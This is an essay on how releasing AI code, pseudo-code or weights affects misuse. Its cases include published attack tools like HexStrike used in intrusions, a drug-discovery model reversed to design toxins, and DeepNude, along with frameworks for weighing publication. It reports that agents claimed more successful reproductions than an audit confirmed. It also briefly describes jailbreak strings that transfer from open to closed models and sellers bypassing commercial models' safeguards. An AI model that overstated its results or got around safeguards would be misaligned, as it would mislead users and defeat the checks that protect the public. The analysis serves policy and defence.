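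Agents can also port a large program, which means rewriting it for another language or platform. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The job involved 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day, a pace at which a person could hardly read the code.

The program's size made the port laborious, but the existing code already specified every setting and special case, including those a paper would leave out. Whenever the agents were unsure, they could in principle run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Agents that work from a paper can compare their results only with the few published numbers, and in RECLAIM they often failed to check even those.

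AI agents make it harder for developers to prevent others from using their source code through a restrictive licence or an unusual programming language. Anyone who obtains a copy can have agents translate it, adapt it to other hardware or remove parts of it. However, porting an AI model's code does not reproduce its weights.

### Who gains most from agents

Agents have made it cheaper to turn pseudo-code into code, but the results are not yet dependable. Competent programmers with little experience of the particular method probably gain most. They can pay for several attempts at a few dollars each, tell the agent to continue when it stops early, and compare the results with the paper. Specialist teams such as the MIT group that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 could already do the work, so agents mainly save them time. None of these experiments measured how much better people do with an agent than without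 one, so this ranking is a judgement based on the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

People who can't program gain less, because they have to rely on the agent's report of whether it succeeded. In RECLAIM, agents reported success in 128 runs, while the audit confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 but had 27. A novice with a plausible but faulty program might never find out what was wrong with it. This obstacle will shrink as agents get better at checking their work, and a novice may need only one success.

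Anyone using an agent to rebuild a system still needs the data and the chips. RECLAIM's largest budget, 96 hours on one H100, would cost about $200. Training GPT-3 once on the same chip would take more than 2,000 times as long, at the speed assumed in the cost table for language models. Agents therefore matter most for methods that are cheap to run, such as small specialised models and the later stages of training.

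## How published code is reused or modified for harm

If a working version of an AI system is public, a person who wants to misuse it doesn't have to rebuild it. They can run it as it is, change its objective or its data, or build it into a larger system.

| Route | What the user does | Skill and resources still needed | Form of release that removes most of this need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Runs the released tool unchanged | Installing it, choosing targets, dealing with failures | Ready-made tool that includes any weights it needs |
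| Changed objective or data | Alters what the program rewards, or gives it different material to learn from or consult | Some programming, enough subject knowledge to judge the output, sometimes compute for retraining | Source code together with data or weights |
| Larger system | Connects the tool to other programs or models | Software engineering, servers, access to a language model | Source code with good documentation and standard connections to other software |

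Pseudo-code can't be used in any of these ways until someone turns it into a working program. Hosted access lets people use a system directly and connect it to other software, but not change its objective.

### Published security tools in real attacks

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Testers commonly share their tools, and some newer tools, such as HexStrike AI, let a language model decide which other tools to run. HexStrike AI's developer, Mohammad Osama, put the code on the software-sharing site GitHub, and it lets models such as Claude and GPT operate about 150 security tools, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. The technology supplier WWT notes that the developer's website presented HexStrike AI as a tool for security researchers.

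In September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that within hours of the tool's release, people on underground forums were talking about using it against newly disclosed flaws. Some claimed that it made a difficult attack much faster. iTnews presented the attacks as fact in its headline, but the evidence it described was a set of screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". People on such forums have reasons to boast, so the posts are weak evidence that anyone had broken into a network with the tool, though they do show that would-be attackers were interested in it.

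Better evidence came in 2026 from Google, which can see what people ask its Gemini model to do. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the Chinese hacking group APT31 posed as a security researcher trying out HexStrike and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets. The next edition, in May, reports that a group with suspected links to China had deployed HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. Google did not say whether either attack succeeded.

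In November 2025, a developer in China posted a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, on GitHub. The evidence linking it to an attack is less direct. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign but doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI. Amazon also published the addresses of two of the attacker's servers. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the security company Team Cymru, reports that the company's own records show one of these servers running CyberStrikeAI and exchanging traffic with FortiGate firewalls.

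The evidence does not establish that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Traffic records show which machines were in contact, but not which program on the server was responsible. Team Cymru last saw the tool on that server on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended. Amazon could also explain the break-ins without the tool. The attacker tried common passwords on devices that were exposed to the internet without multi-factor authentication, and used scripts written by commercial AI services for much of the remaining work.

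Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI on 21 IP addresses between 20 January and 26 February, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. It interpreted this as a sharp increase in operational use, but some of the servers may have belonged to legitimate testers or curious programmers. It also suspects the developer of ties to the Chinese state, partly because the developer listed an award from a state-run vulnerability database and later deleted the mention. That evidence is circumstantial. Once the code was public, anyone could use it, whatever the developer intended.

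Amazon's investigation suggests that attackers who use AI still need skill of their own. Its analysts rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The AI services supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't fix failed attempts or adapt when a network differed from the plan. When defences were good, the attacker gave up and looked for an easier victim. In notes on one organisation, the attacker admitted that the important systems were well protected.

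The campaign compromised more than 600 devices, so these failures hardly mattered overall. A criminal with a ready-made tool and little skill can succeed if any victim will do, but breaking into a particular, well-defended organisation still requires knowing what to do when the tool fails.

Not knowing how to use a tool is becoming less of a barrier for attackers. Google found another Chinese group, APT41, giving Gemini the instruction pages of open-source tools and asking it to explain them and suggest usage examples.

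### Reversing a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. One program proposes molecules, and other models score them higher for a useful effect on the body and lower for predicted toxicity. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that the organisers of a conference at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against chemical and biological weapons, invited the company's researchers to consider how someone might abuse such technology.

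In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe reversing a drug-discovery program's penalty for toxicity so that toxic molecules scored higher. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the models predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

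Such a change can be tiny. Suppose a cycling app finds flat routes by subtracting points for every metre of climbing. If the subtraction becomes an addition, the app finds the hilliest routes instead. Everything else that makes it good at planning routes, such as the maps and the search method, stays the same.

Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and they published neither the new structures nor the altered program. They doubted that withholding them would prevent others from doing the same, because their program resembled open-source software that anyone could download and toxicity data was publicly available. They pointed out that even if they erased the molecules, the knowledge of how to recreate them would remain. They thought a user would still need some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but much less than before.

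However, a predicted molecule is not yet a weapon. The statistical models that produced the scores can be wrong about molecules unlike those they were trained on, and the team didn't check whether anyone could make the new ones. An attacker would also have to produce the substance safely, keep it stable and deliver it. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world has enough chemical weapons. On the first point, Urbina and colleagues replied that software and commercial suppliers can help with the later steps too, and that oversight of the suppliers is weak.

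The critics seem to have the better argument about how much danger the experiment adds. Anyone able to make and deliver a new poison could presumably do the same with a known one, so a list of untested candidates doesn't remove the main obstacle. But the experiment is good evidence of how easily someone with the code and the scoring models can turn a drug-discovery program into one that designs poisons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies, which is fair, as many of them had probably never considered the possibility.

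The experiment also shows why a developer may be unable to remove the dangerous part before publication. The team reversed the toxicity predictor, which is there to keep drugs safe. Making the predictor more accurate would make it more useful both for designing drugs and for designing poisons.

The form of release still affects how easily an outsider could reverse the penalty. Someone with only a hosted version that returned finished drug candidates would have had no access to it. Someone with pseudo-code would have known where the penalty was, but would have had to write the program and train the scoring models before reversing it.

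Changing the data can be even easier than changing the objective. Google saw attackers experimenting with a published add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The add-on draws on more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities that a Chinese bug-reporting platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Access to these cases makes the model examine code more like an experienced specialist, without changing its weights. People can also retrain released weights to remove a model's safeguards.

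### Published code as a component

The group that used HexStrike against the two Asian companies also connected it to a separate memory system, which recorded what the agent had learned about the targets and helped it choose its next tool. The FortiGate attacker used a program, apparently written with AI, that ran two open-source scanners and sorted their results by priority. In both cases, the attackers took the specialised parts from other people's published work and supplied the connections between them.

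The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a larger operation of this type. Investigators found an exposed server from which someone had scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenClaw helped coordinate the work, and an automated pipeline carried out the attacks, scored the hits and collected passwords and other secrets. The operator then sorted through the results and checked the stolen data. How much the agents added is unclear, because criminals were scanning the internet on this scale long before they had AI.

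Some criminals sell services that combine commercial AI models with open-source software. The sellers of one such service, Xanthorox, claimed that it was an independent AI model. Google found that it ran on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed, and on open-source servers that connect a model to other software.

This route requires the most engineering of the three, but much less than it used to. HexStrike uses the Model Context Protocol, a public standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to tools, so its users don't have to write a separate connection for every model. AI agents can write much of the remaining code. Amazon noted that the number and variety of the FortiGate attacker's custom programs would normally suggest a well-funded development team, but the programs came from one person or a very small group.

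Attackers can build hosted models into their software too. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes that the model returns. It needs no released weights, but it needs a working connection to Google's servers, so Google was able to interfere by disabling the accounts and other resources behind the program.

### The argument for publishing attack tools

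Security researchers publish attack tools because defenders need them too. A company that tests its own network with attackers' tools may find its weaknesses before an attacker does. The FortiGate attacker exploited exposed login pages and weak passwords, many of which an ordinary security test would probably have found.

Security testers also report gains from using AI. Bishop Fox, a penetration-testing company, used AI agents connected to its tools to find two leaks of personal information, which together contained more than 12 million records. The company says it would certainly have found them without language models, but that the work would have taken longer. Bishop Fox sells this kind of testing, so its account is partly advertising, but its claim is modest.

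The other part of the argument concerns counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would have had the same knowledge without the publication. If criminals can write or buy equivalent tools, withholding the public version mainly hurts defenders, especially those who can't afford commercial products. The FortiGate campaign gives this some support, because the attacker relied on commercial AI services and widely used testing tools, and might have done just as well if nobody had published CyberStrikeAI. The argument is harder to judge for HexStrike, because nobody knows whether the groups that adopted it had anything comparable.

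Public tools can also be easier to recognise. Team Cymru identified the FortiGate attacker's server as a CyberStrikeAI machine because the tool displays its name to anyone who scans the server for open connections. A private program might have gone unnoticed. But an attacker can edit public code to hide its name. Amazon also warned that finding a common open-source tool on a network doesn't prove an attack took place, because legitimate testers use the same tools.

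The argument for publishing is probably weakest in the first days after a release. An attacker can try a new tool the day it comes out, and forum posts about HexStrike suggest some meant to. A large organisation may need weeks to test its systems and fix the problems it finds. Whether attackers or defenders gain more in the long run depends partly on how capable the tool is.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

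Sometimes a developer decides too late that publication was a mistake. In June 2019, the makers of DeepNude, an app that used AI to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. They had launched it a few months earlier for "entertainment" and said they had greatly underestimated demand, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). They had watermarked the images as a safety measure but concluded that too many people would misuse the app anyway. The Daily Dot reported that they also predicted copies would continue to circulate.

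The app normally downloaded its trained model from online storage once, after installation. By early July that storage was offline, but The Register (2019) found copies of the app on file-sharing networks with the model included. At 2.1 gigabytes, it was small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. Programmers were also reverse-engineering the original or writing their own versions, and posting the results on GitHub. GitHub removed these, but the code had already spread widely online, according to Poynter (2019).

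DeepNude's makers sold a finished app without publishing its source code, but others could copy or rebuild it because buyers had the program and the weights. If the makers had run the model on their own servers and returned only the images, they could have ended the service by shutting the servers down. Others might still have built something similar, but they would have had to train their own model.

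A download creates a complete copy on a machine that the developer doesn't control. The developer usually has no list of everyone who holds a copy, and each holder can easily make more. Deleting the original stops only downloads from that source. Publishing a safer version doesn't help either, because people who want the old one can keep it. Modified copies may have new names and different code, which makes them harder to find and remove. Removing the code from a major site still helps somewhat, because casual users may not look elsewhere, but it does little to stop a determined person.

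A provider of hosted access can at least act after misuse occurs, as Google did with PROMPTSPY and APT31's accounts. But Google reports that attackers now register accounts automatically and switch between them, so the provider has to keep finding and closing new ones.

Tools such as HexStrike can still be partly controlled after publication. HexStrike's developer, Osama, can't recall the code, but it needs a language model to direct it, and a company that hosts the model can refuse to serve an attacker. An attacker who runs a capable open-weight model on their own hardware avoids that control. Each release of stronger weights can therefore make security tools that are already public more dangerous without any change to their code.

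Published attack tools that depend on known flaws become less useful as defenders fix those flaws, although a language model may help a tool find new ones. Several of the FortiGate attacker's attempts failed because the victims had already installed updates that fixed the targeted flaw. People whose photographs are altered with DeepNude have no comparable update to install.

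## How capability changes what is safe to publish

Software makers can fix the flaws that a published attack tool exploits, but no update protects the victims of a fake-nude app. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made such differences central to a framework for judging whether publishing potentially harmful research would, on balance, increase or reduce misuse. The answer depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from publication, and it matters more when a single misuse can do more damage. Pseudo-code that was safe to publish for one generation of a system may therefore be too dangerous to publish for the next.

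### What attackers and defenders gain

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Another research group might also soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility when deciding whether to publish. They suggest researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. For the same reason, they reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

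Attackers also have to understand the knowledge and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without a large investment in equipment and related know-how. Much of the evidence on rebuilding AI systems concerns this step, from Raff's failed attempts to the cost of training GPT-3. Knowledge meant for defence can help attackers too. For instance, a detector's design can show them how to evade it.

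Defenders, too, may already know about a problem or may lack the skill to act on what they read. But they benefit only if a workable defence also exists and is cheap enough for wide adoption.

Software flaws usually meet both conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws on their own. Disclosing a flaw therefore tends to help defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

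Some published flaws are hard to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up the convenience of master keys and change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

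Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits how people normally deal with one another. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The trick relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Even a public warning about such fakes can do harm, since people may stop trusting genuine calls and articles.

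Programs that detect AI-generated material offer limited protection. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that articles its detector missed at first were harder to catch later unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring everyone's calls and might raise false alarms about ordinary ones. The defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers would probably have reached the same insight without the publication.

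Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on examples rather than measurements. Their argument also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. For example, hacking tools often target software that its makers can patch, so the older case for disclosure still partly applies to them. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a paper that fails its test may still be worth publishing.

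### The Goldilocks zone

A publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The range of groups that gain from a publication depends on what it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable groups gain from reading about it. If a publication contains a ready-made attack program that almost anyone can run, groups with little skill gain too.

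A single publication can contain several forms of knowledge, each most useful to a different group of readers. Scientific insight matters most to expert groups that were already close to the discovery. Code matters more to less skilled readers, because experts could write it themselves from the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model, and their importance grows with the cost of training.

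The history of language models fits this pattern. The news that GPT-3 was worth building mattered most to Google and DeepMind. Grover's code mattered most to the two students who replicated GPT-2, and released weights mattered most to the many people who could run a large model but not train one.

The zone also helps in judging the common argument that governments and major criminal groups could do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a developer should consider everyone who might misuse the work, not just the most capable attackers. A hostile state may gain nothing from a paper that helps many smaller groups. They add that even when a paper is published without code, other researchers often produce versions that are easier to use. This happened with AlphaFold 3.

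AI agents probably lower the range of skill at which readers benefit from a publication. Unskilled readers can use published pseudo-code if their agents can turn it into a working program. More skilled readers no longer gain anything from the publication if their agents can rediscover the method. This shift is far from complete, because agents so far fully rebuild only a minority of systems from papers.

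### A numerical example

A simple model shows how capability and skill interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from Shevlane and Dafoe. Publishing is worthwhile if

B > H × E

B is the publication's benefit to society, E is the number of extra successful misuses it causes, and H is the average harm per successful misuse, in the same units as B. H rises with the system's capability.

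Suppose that 100 skilled and 10,000 unskilled people try to misuse the system. Pseudo-code raises the success rate of the skilled people by 2 percentage points and does nothing for the others:

E = 100 × 0.02 = 2

Source code raises the skilled people's success rate by 4 points and the unskilled people's by 0.1 point:

E = (100 × 0.04) + (10,000 × 0.001) = 4 + 10 = 14

If agents let unskilled people use pseudo-code as effectively as code, pseudo-code causes 2 + 10 = 12 extra successes. The table shows the total harm, H × E, at three levels of capability. If the benefit is 20, only the entries below 20 are acceptable.

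| Form of release | Extra successes | Harm at H = 1 | Harm at H = 5 | Harm at H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-code | 2 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Source code | 14 | 14 | 70 | 1,400 |
| Pseudo-code, when unskilled readers have good agents | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,200 |

The highest acceptable H for each form is B divided by E, which is 10 for pseudo-code and about 1.4 for source code. At H = 1 the developer can publish either form, and at H = 100 neither. At H = 5 only the pseudo-code is acceptable, and only while unskilled readers can't use it. Good agents reduce the limit for pseudo-code to about 1.7, almost the same as for source code.

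Publishing source code leads to 14 extra successes, and unskilled people account for 10 of them, although each has only a tiny chance of success. Withholding the code prevents nearly all of this harm as long as unskilled readers need the code.

When both forms are acceptable, a developer should release the one that leaves the larger surplus. If code and pseudo-code each have a benefit of 20, pseudo-code always leaves more, so the developer should release the code only if it does more good. Suppose the code is worth 40 because other researchers can build on it at once, while the pseudo-code is still worth 20. At H = 1, the code leaves a surplus of 26 and the pseudo-code leaves 18. At H = 2, both forms still pass the test, but the code leaves 12 and the pseudo-code leaves 16. The developer should therefore stop releasing code when H passes about 1.7, even though the code on its own would not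 fail the test until about 2.9.

### Where the example breaks down

The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows. If code raised unskilled people's success rate by 0.01 percentage points, it would cause 5 extra successes and be acceptable up to H = 4. If it raised the rate by a full percentage point, it would cause 104 extra successes and be unacceptable even at H = 1. An experiment could hardly tell these cases apart. If 3,000 unskilled volunteers tried a task and all failed, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate was below 1 in 1,000. RECLAIM, the comparison of papers with and without code, had 400 runs, and PaperBench's human test had only eight participants.

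The benefit is no easier to estimate. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave most of it out, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its risks.

The example also ignores defenders. If publication helps them stop attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, E should be the number of new successes minus the number prevented. If the source code causes 14 new successes but helps defenders prevent 15, E is −1, so publication reduces misuse, and the case for publishing becomes stronger as H rises. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise write that a higher potential harm amplifies the consequences of disclosure in either direction. Greater capability is therefore a reason for secrecy only if attackers gain more than defenders.

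Defenders need more detail in some cases than in others. To fix a flaw in a program, they may need to know exactly how an attack on it works. To warn staff about faked voices, a company needs to know only that convincing fakes exist, so publishing the generator's code adds risk without adding much protection. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and publish those more freely than their other work.

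Rare disasters are another problem, because H is the average harm per successful misuse. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful misuses do 1 unit of harm and the other does 10,000. The average is about 101, which is too high to publish either pseudo-code or source code. But the chance that the extra successes caused by publishing include a disaster is only about 2% with pseudo-code and 13% with source code. A developer who published either would probably see only minor misuse and might conclude that publishing had been safe.

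Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that although nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, this isn't evidence of safety when capabilities are rising quickly. Treating it as evidence is a serious mistake because a developer can publish a withheld method later but can't recall a published one.

For these reasons, the model can't produce a reliable number for developers. It is more useful for comparing forms of release. If code helps attackers more than pseudo-code does, and defenders gain about equally from both, code becomes too dangerous to publish at a lower level of capability than pseudo-code. The gap between these two levels shrinks as agents improve.

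### The argument from marginal risk

Much of the debate about open models concerns E, the extra misuse that a release causes. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for a complete assessment of this marginal risk:

1. Name the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
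5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues compared seven studies with this list, they found that six were incomplete. For example, one study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. But the same information was on the internet, and two other studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to it. A lack of information may also not be the main obstacle to an attack.

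Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models for two kinds of misuse. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, as of February 2024. Attackers had long had tools for this, there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models on their own systems. They judged the risk to be considerable for fake intimate images. People with no special skill could use open image models adapted to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and it was too late to stop them from spreading.

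Withholding a release that adds little risk still deprives people of its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that open weights let scientists study and rerun the same model for years, let companies process confidential data on their own machines, and give more people a say in what a model may do. Hosted access can also be unsafe, because users can get around its safeguards and the provider often can't tell whether someone looking for flaws in a program means to fix them or exploit them.

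The argument is strongest as a demand for evidence. A claim that a model is dangerous because it can explain something in a textbook deserves little weight. But an incomplete study doesn't show that the risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that it does. When good evidence is missing, the decision depends on who has to provide it. Özcan and colleagues put this burden on developers, arguing that they should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. A developer can end a delay but can't undo a release, so this rule seems right for systems that might help to cause mass deaths. For a model that can at worst write better spam, the rule would block a lot of useful work for little gain in safety.

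Comparing an open model with closed ones can also understate the risk of releasing it. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An open release can therefore weaken the safeguards of the closed models it is compared with.

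Seger and colleagues also expected improvements in models to help attackers more than defenders, partly because removing a model's safeguards is easier than finding and fixing its weaknesses. These reasons to expect harm don't measure it, so they don't meet the standard that Kapoor and colleagues set.

The two sides disagree more deeply about what belongs in the baseline. Suppose ten groups have each found the same dangerous method. Each can reason that its paper would add no risk because the other nine will publish. If they all reason this way, all ten publish, and attackers get a method they might not have had if the groups had agreed to keep it secret. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore what others may publish. Their rule makes sense when the groups can coordinate, but if they can't, a group that holds back gives up the benefits of publishing without keeping the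 method from attackers.

It seems reasonable for the baseline to include knowledge that is already public, because holding back a new paper won't remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this knowledge, and their objection is still useful when many small additions, each harmless by itself, together make a dangerous method easy to use.

The baseline also changes quickly. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 estimate that open models add little risk in finding software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026, OpenAI had a closed model that it believed could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This doesn't show that today's open models add much risk, but the 2024 estimate may not hold for the next ones.

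### The lines that developers draw

Leading developers define levels of capability in advance and test each model against them, rather than trying to count extra misuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

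| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
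| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

The levels for biology and chemistry match the two ends of the Goldilocks zone. At the High level, a model makes known weapons accessible to people who previously lacked the skill. At the Critical level, it can help experts discover things they could not have discovered themselves.

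OpenAI also includes marginal risk in its definitions. A danger must be "net new" to qualify for the three areas, meaning that the same people couldn't have caused it at the same cost and scale with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2023 policy was similar, according to Seger and colleagues. One of its safety levels applied to models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without a language model.

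Under its own framework, OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The 2025 version of the framework added that OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards and security measures for that level.

This part of the framework became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many research projects connected with Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait for stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to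 Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

A company's limits on what it will release apply only to that company. Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged in 2025 as a possible aid to weapons development, with the version of DeepSeek-R1 released at about the same time. R1 scored higher on a set of general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek let anyone download it. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but neither company's tests would let an outsider compare the two models' risks.

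Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI has to announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but they still allow a more careful company to weaken its safeguards in response to one careless release.

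### Whether the lines cover publication

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers what the company does with its models and has no rule on publishing a methods description, pseudo-code or source code. It applies to new or changed deployments, including agents that only OpenAI's staff use. Releasing a model's weights counts as such a change and can require a new assessment. For that assessment, testers may have to train the model further, as an attacker could.

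The security rules in OpenAI's framework limit which employees can reach sensitive systems and data, and they require multi-factor authentication and outside audits. These measures protect a model against theft but don't determine what a researcher may put in a paper. The closest provision to a publication rule lets OpenAI shorten or redact its published test results to protect safety or intellectual property.

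Later documents have the same focus. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to outside users, but these stages don't include publishing the method.

This gap may make little practical difference to a company like OpenAI, which already has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. It matters more for a university group or an open-model developer that copies OpenAI's thresholds and assumes they cover every kind of release. Such a group could test its own model, find it well below the High level and publish the training method. Even if the test was accurate, a reader with a stronger downloaded model could then use the method to train a system above that level.

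Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the whole family of models and methods likely to follow from it. Critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but other researchers soon built models that users could steer with a headline or similar information. A method should therefore be judged by the most capable system a reader could build with it, using the models and hardware available when the paper appears and for some time afterwards.

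A newer proposal would limit capability itself. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before its model passed each limit. OpenAI suggests setting the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, along with other tests.

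Perplexity would be a poor guide to what is safe to publish. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come largely from the later stages of training, where a published method takes the fewest resources to reuse. The figures OpenAI has released also come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

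## Ways of withholding detail, and how long they hold

A developer that considers full publication too dangerous can delay it, leave out key details, publish pseudo-code instead of code, keep the model on its own servers, or share sensitive material only with vetted people. These options differ in which readers they stop and how they fail.

| Option | Who goes without | Cost to science | Usual way it fails |
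|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everyone, for a time | Later checking, and sometimes lost credit for a discovery | Someone else publishes first, or nobody uses the time to prepare |
| Redaction of key details | Readers who can't work out the missing part | A failed reproduction proves little | Readers infer the missing part or find it by experiment |
| Pseudo-code in place of code | Readers who can't turn it into a program | Duplicated work, and errors that stay hidden | A capable team publishes its own version |
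| Hosted access | People who need the weights or the method | No study of the model's internals | Users get round the safeguards or train copies on the outputs |
| Managed access | People whom the gatekeeper doesn't approve | Slow applications, and some unfair refusals | An approved user passes the material on |
| Non-publication | Everyone outside the organisation | No outside checking or reuse | Rivals find the method, hire someone who knows it, or steal it |

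### Delay, redaction and pseudo-code

Delay works best when someone can use the time to remove the danger. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay does little harm to research because other researchers eventually get the full explanation.

AI has made this practice more urgent. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes the disclosure of critical flaws that advanced AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Some people call these disclosures "Black October". They were part of a worldwide effort to strengthen software before attackers could use the same ability. If one company's model can find a flaw, a rival's may soon find it too, so the time defenders can safely take is probably shrinking.

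When no fix is possible, delaying release only postpones the harm. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave people some months to get used to the idea of machine-written news, but there was still no patch when the full model came out.

The best-known attempt at redaction comes from biology. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Nature* and *Science* to remove key details from two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The board wanted the full versions to go only to health officials and to researchers with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers, and the journals published both in full.

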